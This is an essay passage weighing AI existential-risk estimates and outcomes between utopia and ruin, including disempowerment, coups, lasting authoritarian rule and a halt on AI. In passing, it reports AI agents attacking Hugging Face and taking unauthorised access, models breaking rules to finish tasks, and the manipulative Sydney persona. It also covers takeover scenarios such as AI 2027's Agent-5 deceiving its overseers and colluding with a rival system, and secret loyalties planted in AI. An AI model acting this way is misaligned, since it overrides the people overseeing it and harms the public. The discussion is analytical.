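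Hinton added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it." The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this their main objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. There are no past cases of extinction by AI and no tested theory of it, so a p(doom) is a personal judgement expressed as a number.

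That is a good reason not to base policy on the difference between a 10% and a 20% risk. It's a weaker reason to ignore the estimates altogether, because a government that carries on as before is also making a judgement about the risk. A reader of Hanania argued in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same response, which is to make the chance far smaller.

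The 10% estimate of existential risk from AI has become common enough that language models repeat it. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered a standard survey question about the risk. Their answer matches the latest median among human researchers, but it adds little evidence because the models learned from text in which people discuss these estimates.

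### What AI researchers expect

That survey question comes from AI Impacts, which has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. Its newest results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, appeared in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024, before the models and incidents of 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the main figures, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the earlier average.

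| | 2023 survey | December 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers included | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Chance of extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment, median | 5% | 10% |
| The same, mean | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Share of researchers who put it at 10% or more | 38–51%, depending on the question | 51%, three wordings combined |
| Year by which machines have an even chance of outperforming people at every task | 2047 | 2042 |
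| Year by which every occupation has an even chance of being automatable | 2116 | 2098 |

The answers changed less than the doubling of the median suggests. The mean rose by about two percentage points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half choose 10% or above, and only 51% did.

Hanania notes that a quarter of researchers put the risk at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. This disagreement matters more than the median estimate to an outsider deciding how far to trust the field.

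About one in ten of the people AI Impacts invited responded. If worried researchers were more likely to answer, the results exaggerate the worry. In a discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano supposed they were three times as likely to respond. Even then, about 26% of the field would put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more, down from 51% of respondents. Selection can also work the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve, and AI Impacts thinks its sample contains too few people from the frontier companies, which publish less than they used to.

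Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also criticized how the 2023 survey framed its question about extinction. AI Impacts replied that it had randomly assigned researchers to three versions of the question, and that each version produced a median of 5% or 10%. Framing clearly does affect some of the answers. In the latest survey, the two dates at the bottom of the table, for machines outperforming people at every task and for machines being able to do every job, are 56 years apart, although a machine that could do the first could presumably do the second. The answers about extinction seem more stable, but experts in building AI aren't necessarily good at forecasting its effects on society.

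### How much probability lies in the middle

AI Impacts asks researchers to assume that machines will outperform people at every task, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes: extremely good, such as rapid growth in human flourishing; on balance good; more or less neutral; on balance bad; and extremely bad, such as human extinction. It asks about all five because a question about extinction alone can't show whether people who expect humanity to survive also expect paradise.

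In 2016 the median answers were 20% for extremely good, 25% for on balance good, 10% for on balance bad and 5% for extremely bad. The two extremes add up to 25%, so the typical researcher gave roughly three-quarters to the outcomes in between, although medians of separate answers don't have to add up to 100%. The median for extremely bad was still 5% in 2022.

In a 2023 survey, 68% of AI researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. AI Impacts concluded that high hopes and serious fears usually go together. Hardly any of the researchers were confident of either extreme, so the common picture of two opposing camps is misleading.

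Coverage of the September 2026 results has concentrated on extinction, but the answers about extinction set only an upper limit on the probability of outcomes between utopia and ruin. If the average researcher gives 18% to extinction or permanent disempowerment, the other 82% covers everything from a golden age to a miserable world that could still recover.

In a smaller poll in October 2026, the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers what effect AI would have on humanity in the long run, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Almost half, 48.5%, expected a very or fairly good effect. Another 19.4% expected a somewhat negative effect, twice the 9.7% who expected an extremely negative one. These figures are shares of respondents, not probabilities of each outcome, and the sample is too small for much precision.

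Researchers' worries about the next 30 years also fall mostly between utopia and ruin. In the December 2024 survey, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern. Around 70% said the same of authoritarian control and growing inequality, and 46% said it of powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also describes a different study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. A researcher who worries more about other problems can still put the existential risk at 10%.

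### The case that only two outcomes can last

According to one argument, the opinions recorded in these surveys are wrong because a system far more capable than people will either share their aims or not. If it does, it can cure diseases, end poverty and prevent later disasters. If it doesn't, people will get in its way and lose. On this view, the first system to reach this level can improve itself faster than anyone can catch up, so no rival can correct the result and whatever it establishes will be permanent.

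People's aims are complicated, and the argument assumes that getting them slightly wrong is as bad as getting them entirely wrong. Suppose a good future depends on ten things, and a superintelligence provides nine of them perfectly and none of the tenth. That future is worth 90% of the best possible one if its value is the sum of the ten, but nothing if its value is their product. Yudkowsky argued for something like the product in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He suggested that a mind with every human value except a dislike of boredom might fill the universe with one excellent experience, repeated for ever.

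He may be right about some values. A future without consciousness would be worth nothing to most people, but one with less privacy or art than they wanted would still be worth a good deal. A system could also share the aims of only one government or company, or have aims too narrow to lead it to seek control of the world. Today's models mostly follow instructions and sometimes break rules to finish a task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been trying to find out how a test worked, not to gain power over people. Yudkowsky would reply that small flaws of this kind become fatal as capability grows, which is possible, but we can't tell from today's models.

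Whether an early lead would become overwhelming depends on how fast AI improves once it does its own research. If capability doubles every six months, a leader six months ahead is twice as capable as its rival, but the same lead makes it 64 times as capable if AI research shortens the doubling time to one month. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that 25 leading researchers from frontier companies and universities were divided over whether such an acceleration, known as an intelligence explosion, will happen. Some experimental systems, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, already propose and test changes to their own code, but *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* cautions that this doesn't demonstrate self-sustaining acceleration.

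Physical limits could also slow an intelligence explosion. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues point out in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* that AI depends on people to mine metals, run power stations and build chip factories. They expect a superintelligence to understand this and protect the people it needs. Automating the whole supply chain would take a long time, and each major step would give people a chance to intervene. This is a strong objection to the idea that a machine could kill everyone soon after its creation and carry on by itself, but a weaker objection to a slower takeover. A system that needed people for 20 years could cooperate with them until they had built the robots that would replace them, especially if each step made the system's owners richer.

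Permanence is easiest to establish for extinction. For other outcomes, the best argument is that a world between utopia and ruin won't stay there. Suppose such a world has a 20% chance (an invented figure) each decade of falling into some permanent state. The chance that it is still in between is then 11% after a century and about 1% after two. On this view, something will eventually settle the future, even if AGI doesn't do so in one day.

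But this argument does not limit the permanent states to two, since a dictatorship that could never fall would be a third. It also does not show that a good world is safe for ever, because a civilisation that survives AGI might still destroy itself later. And even if the world stayed between utopia and ruin for only a century, that would be a whole lifetime for anyone alive now.

The argument for a two-outcome future depends on three claims: that aims are all or nothing, that an early lead becomes overwhelming, and that the result is permanent. Someone who gives the first claim an 80% chance, and each later claim an 80% chance if the earlier ones are true, should put the chance that all three are true at about 51%. That is high enough to take the two-outcome future very seriously, but it still leaves reason to plan for other outcomes.

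### "AI as Normal Technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reject the description of AI's future as utopia or ruin. By "normal" they mean that people will stay in control of AI and that it will change society over decades. They still consider it important, and compare it to electricity and the internet.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method and putting it to use. A laboratory can train a better model in months, but companies must then build products around it, and workers, managers and regulators must change how they operate, which has always taken much longer. Electric motors took around 40 years to raise factory output much because owners had to redesign their factories around them. Adoption is slower still in hospitals, power grids and other places where mistakes can kill people, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to limit how much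 power anyone gives to an unreliable system.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. A very intelligent system with no access to money, weapons or networks can't do much, and people can restrict its access, monitor what it does and shut it off when it fails. So they want governments to prepare society to withstand many kinds of accident and misuse. They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few trusted organisations, since that would concentrate power and leave everyone relying on those few to avoid mistakes.

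Scott Alexander and members of the AI Futures Project replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that, among other things, people were already adopting language models without waiting for their institutions to approve. Slow adoption elsewhere also would not rule out an intelligence explosion, which would only require an AI company to use its own models for research. A company can do that long before hospitals trust the models with patients.

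The Hugging Face attack supports both sides to some extent. OpenAI's agents took access that no institution had decided to give them, so slow adoption offered no protection. But the damage was small and the remedies were mostly ordinary. Narayanan and Kapoor's view fits the models of 2026 better than it fits the models of a world in which AI does most AI research. Unlike people who fear an intelligence explosion, they don't expect that world to bring a sudden loss of control.

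### Who gains from talk of salvation and doom

Some critics focus more on whom the two-outcome story helps than on whether it is true. O’Sullivan argues that executives who warn of catastrophe while racing to build the technology make themselves look like the only people who can protect humanity from their own products. Meanwhile, he writes, attention moves away from people AI already harms, such as warehouse workers under constant automated surveillance. Lindsay adds that "dreams of AGI paradise and nightmares of AGI apocalypse" both help to sell AI products and policies to investors and defence ministries.

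The commercial motive is a good reason to discount what executives say, though a company can also profit from saying something true. In a series of interviews with current and former laboratory staff, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her (Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*). But the motive doesn't fully explain these predictions. Good, Vinge and Bostrom had no AI companies to promote. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely, and Coxon had just given up his job when he said his warning was "not a marketing stunt".

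Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from AI's present harms. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), reports three experiments with 10,800 people. Participants who read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more throughout. This is good evidence about the public but weaker evidence about legislators and funders, who have limited time and money to divide. O'Sullivan's examples concern this second group. He notes that the 2023 US executive order placed its firmest duties on developers of very large models, though Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

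Richards and colleagues make a more careful version of the argument about limited attention. They compare the case for making extinction a global priority to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad, however unlikely. By the same logic, any disaster bad enough would take precedence over everything else. They want research on extinction to continue, but to compete with other problems according to how likely extinction is.

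People who think the risk is high accept this rule but dispute the probability. Pascal's wager depends on a tiny chance, and a 10% chance of a plane crash is not tiny. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Richards and colleagues also suspected that most AI researchers don't really believe the danger is serious, since they would not want anyone to stop their work. The latest AI Impacts survey only partly supports this. When asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% of researchers chose a slower one, 34% a faster one and 29% the present one.

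### What the word "gamble" can hide

Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives", and Bengio has described the present course as "playing Russian roulette with humanity". Comparing AI development to gambling conveys that the people involved don't know what will happen and are going ahead anyway, but it can also hide three errors.

One problem with comparing AI to Russian roulette is that the game has only two outcomes, while surveys suggest that most researchers expect neither utopia nor ruin. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 specialists in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk. It counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused, for example, over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. In a p(doom) estimate, disasters on that scale count as survival, even though they would be among the worst events of most people's lives.

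Treating the odds as fixed is another error, and Amodei rejects the image of "grim cosmic dice" for that reason. He recalls that people already talked this way when he was deciding whether to work in the field. He writes that the danger depends on how carefully developers train a system, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they are willing or legally required to hold it back. He believes the right choices can make the risks "very small".

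The experts in the 2025 study judged that 18 of the 24 risks had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual. With practical safeguards, that number fell to five, although every risk stayed above 5%. A single p(doom) averages over such possibilities. For example, if the risk is 5% with careful development and 40% with a rush, and both are equally likely, the average is 22.5%. Quoting only the average hides the fact that careful development would lower the risk by 35 percentage points. A low estimate is also no argument against regulation, because the forecaster may be assuming that regulation will happen.

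Amodei's objection is right about dice, but it gives less reassurance than he suggests. Even if people can reduce a risk, going ahead before they do is still a gamble. And no developer controls the odds alone. If ten developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 9.6%. If one of them becomes perfectly safe, the total falls only to 8.6%. He answers that good practices spread to rivals and that a law should bind the rest, so how much the odds can change depends on whether either happens.

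Yudkowsky rejects the comparison to a gamble for the opposite reason. He refuses to give a percentage because he regards death as the expected result of building superhuman AI with present methods, just as falling is the expected result of stepping off a roof. He thinks the only choice that changes the odds much is not to build it.

This leads to the third error, the assumption that nobody can decline the gamble. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev compare texts by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the investor Marc Andreessen and the DAIR institute, which studies AI's present harms. They argue that people who fear extinction, people who want to accelerate AI and many critics of its present harms all tend to treat its course as predetermined, which leaves governments with only extreme options. This criticism fits Andreessen better than MIRI, which wants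 governments to stop superintelligence and so must believe that they can. Irving, who puts the risk at about 50%, told Reuters that the companies exaggerate their coordination problem and could simply stop by themselves.

Most people, however, have no say. A Russian roulette player chooses to take the risk, whereas a few companies and governments are making the decision about AI for everyone. Someone who would accept a 5% risk for a cure may still object to Altman or Amodei accepting it for her children. Safer methods would lower the risk, but she would still have no say. A halt would also impose a decision on other people, including patients who would have accepted the risk.

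## Outcomes between utopia and ruin

Several writers have tried to list what could follow AGI besides utopia and ruin. The best-known list is in *Life 3.0*, a 2017 book by Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute. Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarised his twelve scenarios. (An upload is a human mind copied onto a computer.)

| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | People, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences live in peace under property rights |
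| Egalitarian utopia | People, cyborgs and uploads live in peace without property, on a guaranteed income |
| Benevolent dictator | An AI runs society under strict rules, and most people approve |
| Protector god | An almost all-powerful AI makes people happy but hides so well that many doubt it exists |
| Gatekeeper | A superintelligence does little except prevent another one, and progress stops for ever |
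| Enslaved god | People confine a superintelligence and use its inventions for good or ill |
| Zookeeper | An AI keeps some people, who feel like zoo animals |
| Descendants | AIs replace people, who see them as worthy heirs |
| Conquerors | An AI gets rid of people |
| 1984 | A human surveillance state permanently bans the research that leads to superintelligence |
| Reversion | People go back to a life without modern technology |
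| Self-destruction | People wipe themselves out by other means first |

Humanity disappears in only three of the twelve, and in one of those it goes willingly. Most of the others differ in who holds power, which a p(doom) can't express. Tegmark now campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, yet the only lasting halts that people impose on his list involve a surveillance state or the end of modern technology. (The prohibition he supports could end once superintelligence was safe and the public wanted it.)

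His list barely covers AI that changes society without becoming superintelligent. *Five Worlds of AI*, by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, describes two such worlds with much the same technology. In "Futurama" AI improves life about as much as the industrial revolution did, while in "AI-Dystopia" governments and companies use it for surveillance and control.

### The two endings of "AI 2027"

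The scenario *AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose best AI system appears to be working against it. A committee that oversees the company must decide whether to slow down.

In one ending it races on. The next system, Agent-5, wins the committee's trust and gradually takes over the work of government and industry. It then makes a secret bargain with its Chinese counterpart, and the two governments mistake the bargain for a peace treaty. After a short period of great prosperity, an AI that the two systems designed together kills almost everyone in 2030.

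In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers shut down the suspect system and build new ones whose reasoning they can read. To protect the American lead, the president closes the AGI projects of five trailing companies and has most of their chips sold to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028 and behaves as intended. Poverty and many diseases disappear, but a committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials controls the AI. The story leaves open whether they give up that control, which they could probably keep indefinitely.

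Rodriguez and Cox describe the scenario's two endings as extinction and an irreversible concentration of power, which is more accurate than calling the second the happy ending, as people often do. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, recommends neither.

### A gradual loss of influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future without any AI rebelling and without any sudden advance. Markets, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that these systems cannot work without human labour and thought, a need that AI could remove.

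Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. Companies make what ordinary people want because ordinary people have money, and they have money mainly because their work is useful. If AI did most work better and more cheaply, a company that kept people in charge of its decisions would lose business to one that didn't. Students would stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, so employers would turn to AI sooner. People might get little warning from their wages, which rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete in a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present.

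States also have practical reasons to look after their citizens, since they need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments funded by oil revenue depend less on taxpayers and can ignore them more easily. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of a state funded by taxes from AI companies. They also think automated police could stop protests before they grew.

Their argument about culture is less familiar. A harmful ideology has always needed living people to spread it, so one that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now spread ideas too. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, manipulative persona called Sydney. Later models trained on news stories about Sydney, and a few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in other companies' models. Sydney did little harm, but it is an early example of a cultural pattern that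 lasts partly because machines reproduce it easily.

A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this only moves the problem, because citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a slower route to superintelligence, includes such a payment, called the Citizen's Dividend. The dividend would make the average person far richer, but people would still need a way to stop a government from taking it away.

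In the milder version of this future, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people get richer but have less and less influence over what happens. They compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who make more elaborate art and reach larger audiences than before but have little say in the states they live in. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

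It's hard to believe that people would let this happen if their AI systems did what they asked. They could ask those systems how to keep their influence, and they could vote to limit automation while votes still counted. Kulveit and colleagues answer that anyone who holds back would lose out to competitors, and that companies would use their growing wealth to shape laws and public opinion. This is a version of the race argument, and both are weaker if the competitors can agree on common rules.

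*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies another assumption, that technology will keep advancing while people lose power. Mass unemployment might interrupt that advance through strikes, elections or a collapse in consumer spending. The early steps that Kulveit and colleagues describe are plausible, and companies already lobby against rules that would cost them money. The claim that nobody could reverse the process is much more speculative, because it requires states that can do without human workers, soldiers and officials.

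### Seizure of power by a small group

Someone could also take power on purpose. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out that even dictators now depend on other people, who can refuse to obey. In October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. The security forces waiting there did not attack them, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

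A leader with sufficiently advanced AI could replace soldiers and officials with systems loyal only to him. The head of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into systems that the army or government later bought. In *AI 2027*, a chief executive could do this by ordering one generation of AI to make the next one secretly obedient to him. Officials or executives could also keep the best systems for planning, persuasion and cyberattacks to themselves, and use them to gain enough power for a coup. Davidson and colleagues think that heads of state, military officials and leaders of frontier AI projects are the most likely to try, and that they could succeed even in an established democracy.

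AI would also make a plot easier to hide. Suppose each conspirator has a 1% chance of giving it away. A plot that needs 500 people then stays secret only 0.7% of the time, while one that needs ten stays secret 90% of the time. (The 1% is invented, and real conspirators' chances of talking aren't independent.)

This future requires AI that obeys somebody, because nobody can use a superintelligence to rule if nobody can control it. Progress on alignment could therefore lower the risk from AI itself while raising the risk from the people who own it. An attempted coup could also have a worse result, in which a misaligned AI takes power for itself. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that the plotters would have to trust their AI with great power and could hardly use other people to keep it in check.

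Davidson and colleagues propose that companies audit their AI systems for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several parties, and that governments buy critical systems from more than one supplier. Wider access makes a coup harder because rivals have comparable AI, but it also increases the number of organisations that must be protected against thieves and careless users. Safety advocates who want only a few trusted laboratories to have the most dangerous models face the same trade-off.

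### Authoritarian rule that doesn't end

Authoritarian governments have usually ended because the ruler died without a secure successor, his allies turned against him, mass protests broke out or a foreign army invaded. AI could help a government already in power guard against most of these. The ruler could use it to monitor his allies as closely as his opponents, and automated forces would fire on a crowd when human soldiers might refuse.

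Succession is harder to secure, since heirs often change their predecessors' policies. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists the first immortal beings and AGI-enforced institutions among the developments that could fix the future's course. An AGI could keep enforcing a constitution after everyone who wrote it had died, and backup copies would prevent its instructions from changing. Medicine that ended ageing might solve the problem more simply by keeping the ruler alive.

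An authoritarian government would still have foreign rivals, so its rule is most likely to be permanent if it controls the world or if the great powers agree to leave each other alone. No regime has had to last thousands of years, and small faults in such a government's AI might bring it down in ways nobody can predict. But even if its rule weren't permanent, it could outlast everyone now alive.

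### Slow, uneven change

AI may also develop or spread too slowly to produce any of these futures soon. *Advanced AI*, a report by the Centre for Future Generations (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), includes a plateau in capability among its scenarios. If capability plateaus, or adoption is as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, some occupations shrink while others grow, countries regulate AI differently, and governments respond to accidents after they happen. Politics, including its wars and injustices, continues much as before.

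Workers' share of American income supports this view, having stayed near 60% for more than a century, through tractors, assembly lines and computers. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do more complex ones, but AI may be able to do those too. If they are right, workers' share should eventually start to fall and keep falling. A slow change could therefore turn into gradual disempowerment, and for some years nobody could tell which was happening.

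A halt would not be worthwhile if AI capability were about to level off anyway. It would prevent little harm and little benefit, and its main effect might be to give governments new powers to monitor computing. A halt would do more harm if steady progress were going to bring better medicines without much danger, because people would wait longer for them.

### Why survival may not be enough

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks people who care about the long-run future pay too much attention to survival. In the essay series *Better Futures*, he and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought argue that a civilisation can avoid every catastrophe and still miss most of what it could have achieved.

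In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) gives an example close to his own views, in which humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and a surviving future is worth, on average, 10% of the best one it could feasibly reach. Removing all risk to survival would raise the chance of surviving by 20 percentage points, a gain of 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise its worth from 10% to 100% in the 80% of cases where humanity survives, a gain of 72%, or 36 times as much. Even raising the average to 12.5% would be as good as removing all risk to survival.

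If *S* is the chance of survival and *F* is the average value of a surviving future as a fraction of the best, the gain from making every surviving future the best possible, divided by the gain from making survival certain, is *S*(1 − *F*)/[(1 − *S*)*F*]. This ratio is 361 if survival is 95% likely and the average surviving future is worth 5% of the best. If survival is only 20% likely and the average surviving future is worth 80% of the best, the ratio is 1/16, and survival matters far more.

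The 10% figure seems low for a world without war, disease or poverty. MacAskill calls such a world a "common-sense utopia" and thinks it might still fall far short of the best people could achieve. A rich society can do something terrible without noticing, as slave-owning societies did, and a future one might create conscious digital minds and mistreat them. It might also settle only a tiny part of the space it could reach.

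Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, by Moorhouse and MacAskill, argues that a near-best future is a narrow target because a society has to get many things right. If a future's value is the product of ten factors and society achieves 80% on each, that future is worth only about 11% of the best one. The paper applies to people a line of reasoning similar to the one Yudkowsky used about an AI with slightly wrong aims.

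Disagreements in population ethics, the study of how many people there should be and how well off they should be, show why playing safe may not help. On some views, adding enormous numbers of people with modestly good lives makes a world much better. On critical-level views, adding lives below a certain quality makes it worse. According to *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a society that gets this wrong could lose almost all potential value, and many other moral questions also lack an answer that most reasonable views would accept.

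Forethought's *Is eutopia the default outcome?* calls a moral view "easygoing" if it rates many futures as nearly best and "fussy" if it rates few that way. For example, the view that value stops growing once a few billion people live excellent lives is easygoing. The view that twice as many galaxies of happy people are twice as good is fussy, because it implies that a perfect society on only one planet would be almost a total loss. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most plausible views are fussy, but a reader who can't accept that a perfect planet would be almost a total loss has a reason to reject the fussy view.

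A narrow target can still be easy to hit if people aim at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of aeroplanes, which are common even though very few arrangements of metal can fly. But engineers agree on what counts as flying and can test their designs, whereas people who disagree about what makes a future good have no such test.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* makes the more basic criticism that multiplying factors between zero and one can never give a negative value, though some futures would be worse than nothing, such as those containing vast suffering. MacAskill takes those futures seriously but mostly writes about improving good ones. The paper also argues that MacAskill understates his conclusion. With hundreds of factors, an average future might be worth so little compared with the best that improving it would matter astronomically more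 than surviving, even if improving it were extremely difficult. A result that extreme may be a better reason to doubt the multiplication than to neglect extinction.

In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns that a future only a tiny fraction as good as the best one isn't necessarily bleak. Today's world without its pain and violence might be such a future, and most people would be delighted to live in it.

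MacAskill considers tractability the strongest objection to his argument, because people know much better how to lower the risk of a pandemic than how to improve a civilisation centuries from now. He therefore claims only that the two kinds of work are of similar importance. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* accepts that the case "stands or falls" with the actions available. MacAskill would aim for "viatopia" rather than have anyone choose an ideal society now. In viatopia, existential risk is low, many moral views flourish and people make big decisions carefully, so that they can find the best futures later.

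### An example with three outcomes

To see when survival matters more than quality, suppose extinction has a 10% chance and a value of 0, a mediocre future has a 60% chance and a value of 0.2, and a near-best future has a 30% chance and a value of 1. The expected value is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.42.

If someone removes the risk of extinction and the other two outcomes keep their proportions, their chances become two-thirds and one-third. The expected value rises to about 0.467, a gain of 0.047. If someone instead leaves extinction at 10% but moves ten percentage points from the mediocre future to the near-best one, the gain is 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.08. Improving the future is worth more here, but other numbers reverse the result:

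| Change to the example | Gain from removing extinction | Gain from improving the future |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.047 | 0.08 |
| Extinction has a 30% chance, and the rest keep their proportions | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| The mediocre future is worth 0.6 | 0.073 | 0.04 |
| Only five points can move to the near-best future | 0.047 | 0.04 |
| The mediocre future is worth −0.2 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

With the original values and proportions, eliminating the risk of extinction is worth more than shifting ten percentage points of probability from the mediocre future to a better one if that risk exceeds about 17%. Many of the estimates from alarmed researchers are higher than that. Per percentage point, however, improving the future is worth more than reducing extinction risk at any level of risk, unless the mediocre future is worth more than 0.4. The better use of effort therefore depends on how hard it is to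 shift a percentage point of each, which nobody knows.

The value of the mediocre future depends partly on who is judging. To someone who wants to fill galaxies with flourishing lives, a comfortable world on Earth may be worth far less than 0.2. A parent who wants her children to live long and happy lives might value the same world at 0.9. At that value, removing the risk of extinction gains 0.093, while improving the future gains only 0.01, so she should put survival first.

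### What each future implies for stopping AI

Delay most clearly helps against a sudden loss of control, because researchers can use the time to make systems safer. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), supporters of Plan A argue that a slower timeline would also reduce concentrated power and mass unemployment, and give governments more time to make policy.

A halt would do less about gradual disempowerment. Most plans let people keep using existing models, so companies could keep replacing workers with them for years. A halt would at least limit how much of the work AI could take over and give legislators time to change the rules on tax and ownership. The Statement on Superintelligence asks for a halt to last until scientists agree that superintelligence is controllable, but Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence even to AI systems that do as they're told. A halt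 could therefore meet that condition and end with this problem unsolved. Governments could also track the measures Kulveit and colleagues suggest, such as AI's share of the economy and of major corporate decisions.

Slower progress should make a coup harder, because a few months' lead is worth less when capability grows slowly. But if a government slowed progress by merging or closing most of the competing projects, as the president does in *AI 2027*, a coup would become easier. Plan A tries to avoid this with its rule on open research and by having several companies in several countries advance slowly together. One reader of the plan expected a government convinced of the danger to take over the companies rather than leave superintelligence to them.

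The danger of lasting rule by a few is greatest when a few powers run the halt, because they would have the best existing models and the right to inspect everyone else. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is a useful comparison. It recognises five nuclear powers, all of which had tested a bomb before 1967, and forbids other members to acquire one. The five promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Members were to decide the treaty's future after 25 years, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. It has probably helped to prevent nuclear war, but all five still have nuclear weapons.

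In the three-outcome example, suppose a halt lowers the chance of extinction from 10% to 5%, and all five percentage points go to the mediocre future. Expected value rises by only 0.01. If the halt also entrenches its enforcers, moving two points from the near-best future to the mediocre one, that shift lowers expected value by 0.016. The net effect is a loss of 0.006, even though the halt halves the risk of extinction. If the mediocre future is worth 0.6 rather than 0.2, the same halt is worthwhile, with a net gain of 0.022. People who agree on the risk of extinction can therefore disagree about a halt because they rate life under its enforcers differently.

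*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) proposes explicitly temporary commitments, measures to prevent autocracy after AGI, and a slower intelligence explosion. A halt that followed this advice would expire unless its members renewed it, and no single country could control the inspectors. The expiry date would make entrenchment harder, but it would also help a government that wanted to resume racing.

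### What people could correct later

Nobody can correct extinction. For the other outcomes, it depends on who still has the power to change course:

| Outcome | Who could correct it | When the chance would end |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | Voters, workers and governments | When states no longer need people's work, taxes or obedience |
| AI-enabled coup | Officials, soldiers and rivals with comparable AI | When loyal AI has replaced the officials and soldiers, and no rival can resist |
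| Authoritarian rule | The ruler's allies, the public and other countries | When AI secures the succession and the regime has no serious rival |
| Slow, uneven change | Voters, courts and competitors | It need not end |
| International halt | Member governments | When the enforcers can prevent anyone from ending it |

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill replies to the sceptical view that almost nothing people do now will matter in a million years because later generations will undo it. He expects the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possibilities differ, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. One such reason is space settlement, since a government on Earth might have little power over settlers around another star. That would still leave most of the question of how good the future will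 be open.

A mediocre future is also worth more if people can correct it. If it has an even chance of becoming near-best later, its expected value rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and preventing extinction becomes more valuable than improving the future directly. MacAskill's case is therefore stronger for permanent mediocre futures, such as a dictatorship nobody can remove, than for a poor start that later generations could improve.

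Supporters of a halt can use the same reasoning. If governments stop AI and the danger turns out to have been small, they can start again, whereas nobody can reverse an extinction. But people who die waiting for a cure can't be brought back, and the argument assumes that governments will still be free to end the halt when they discover their mistake.
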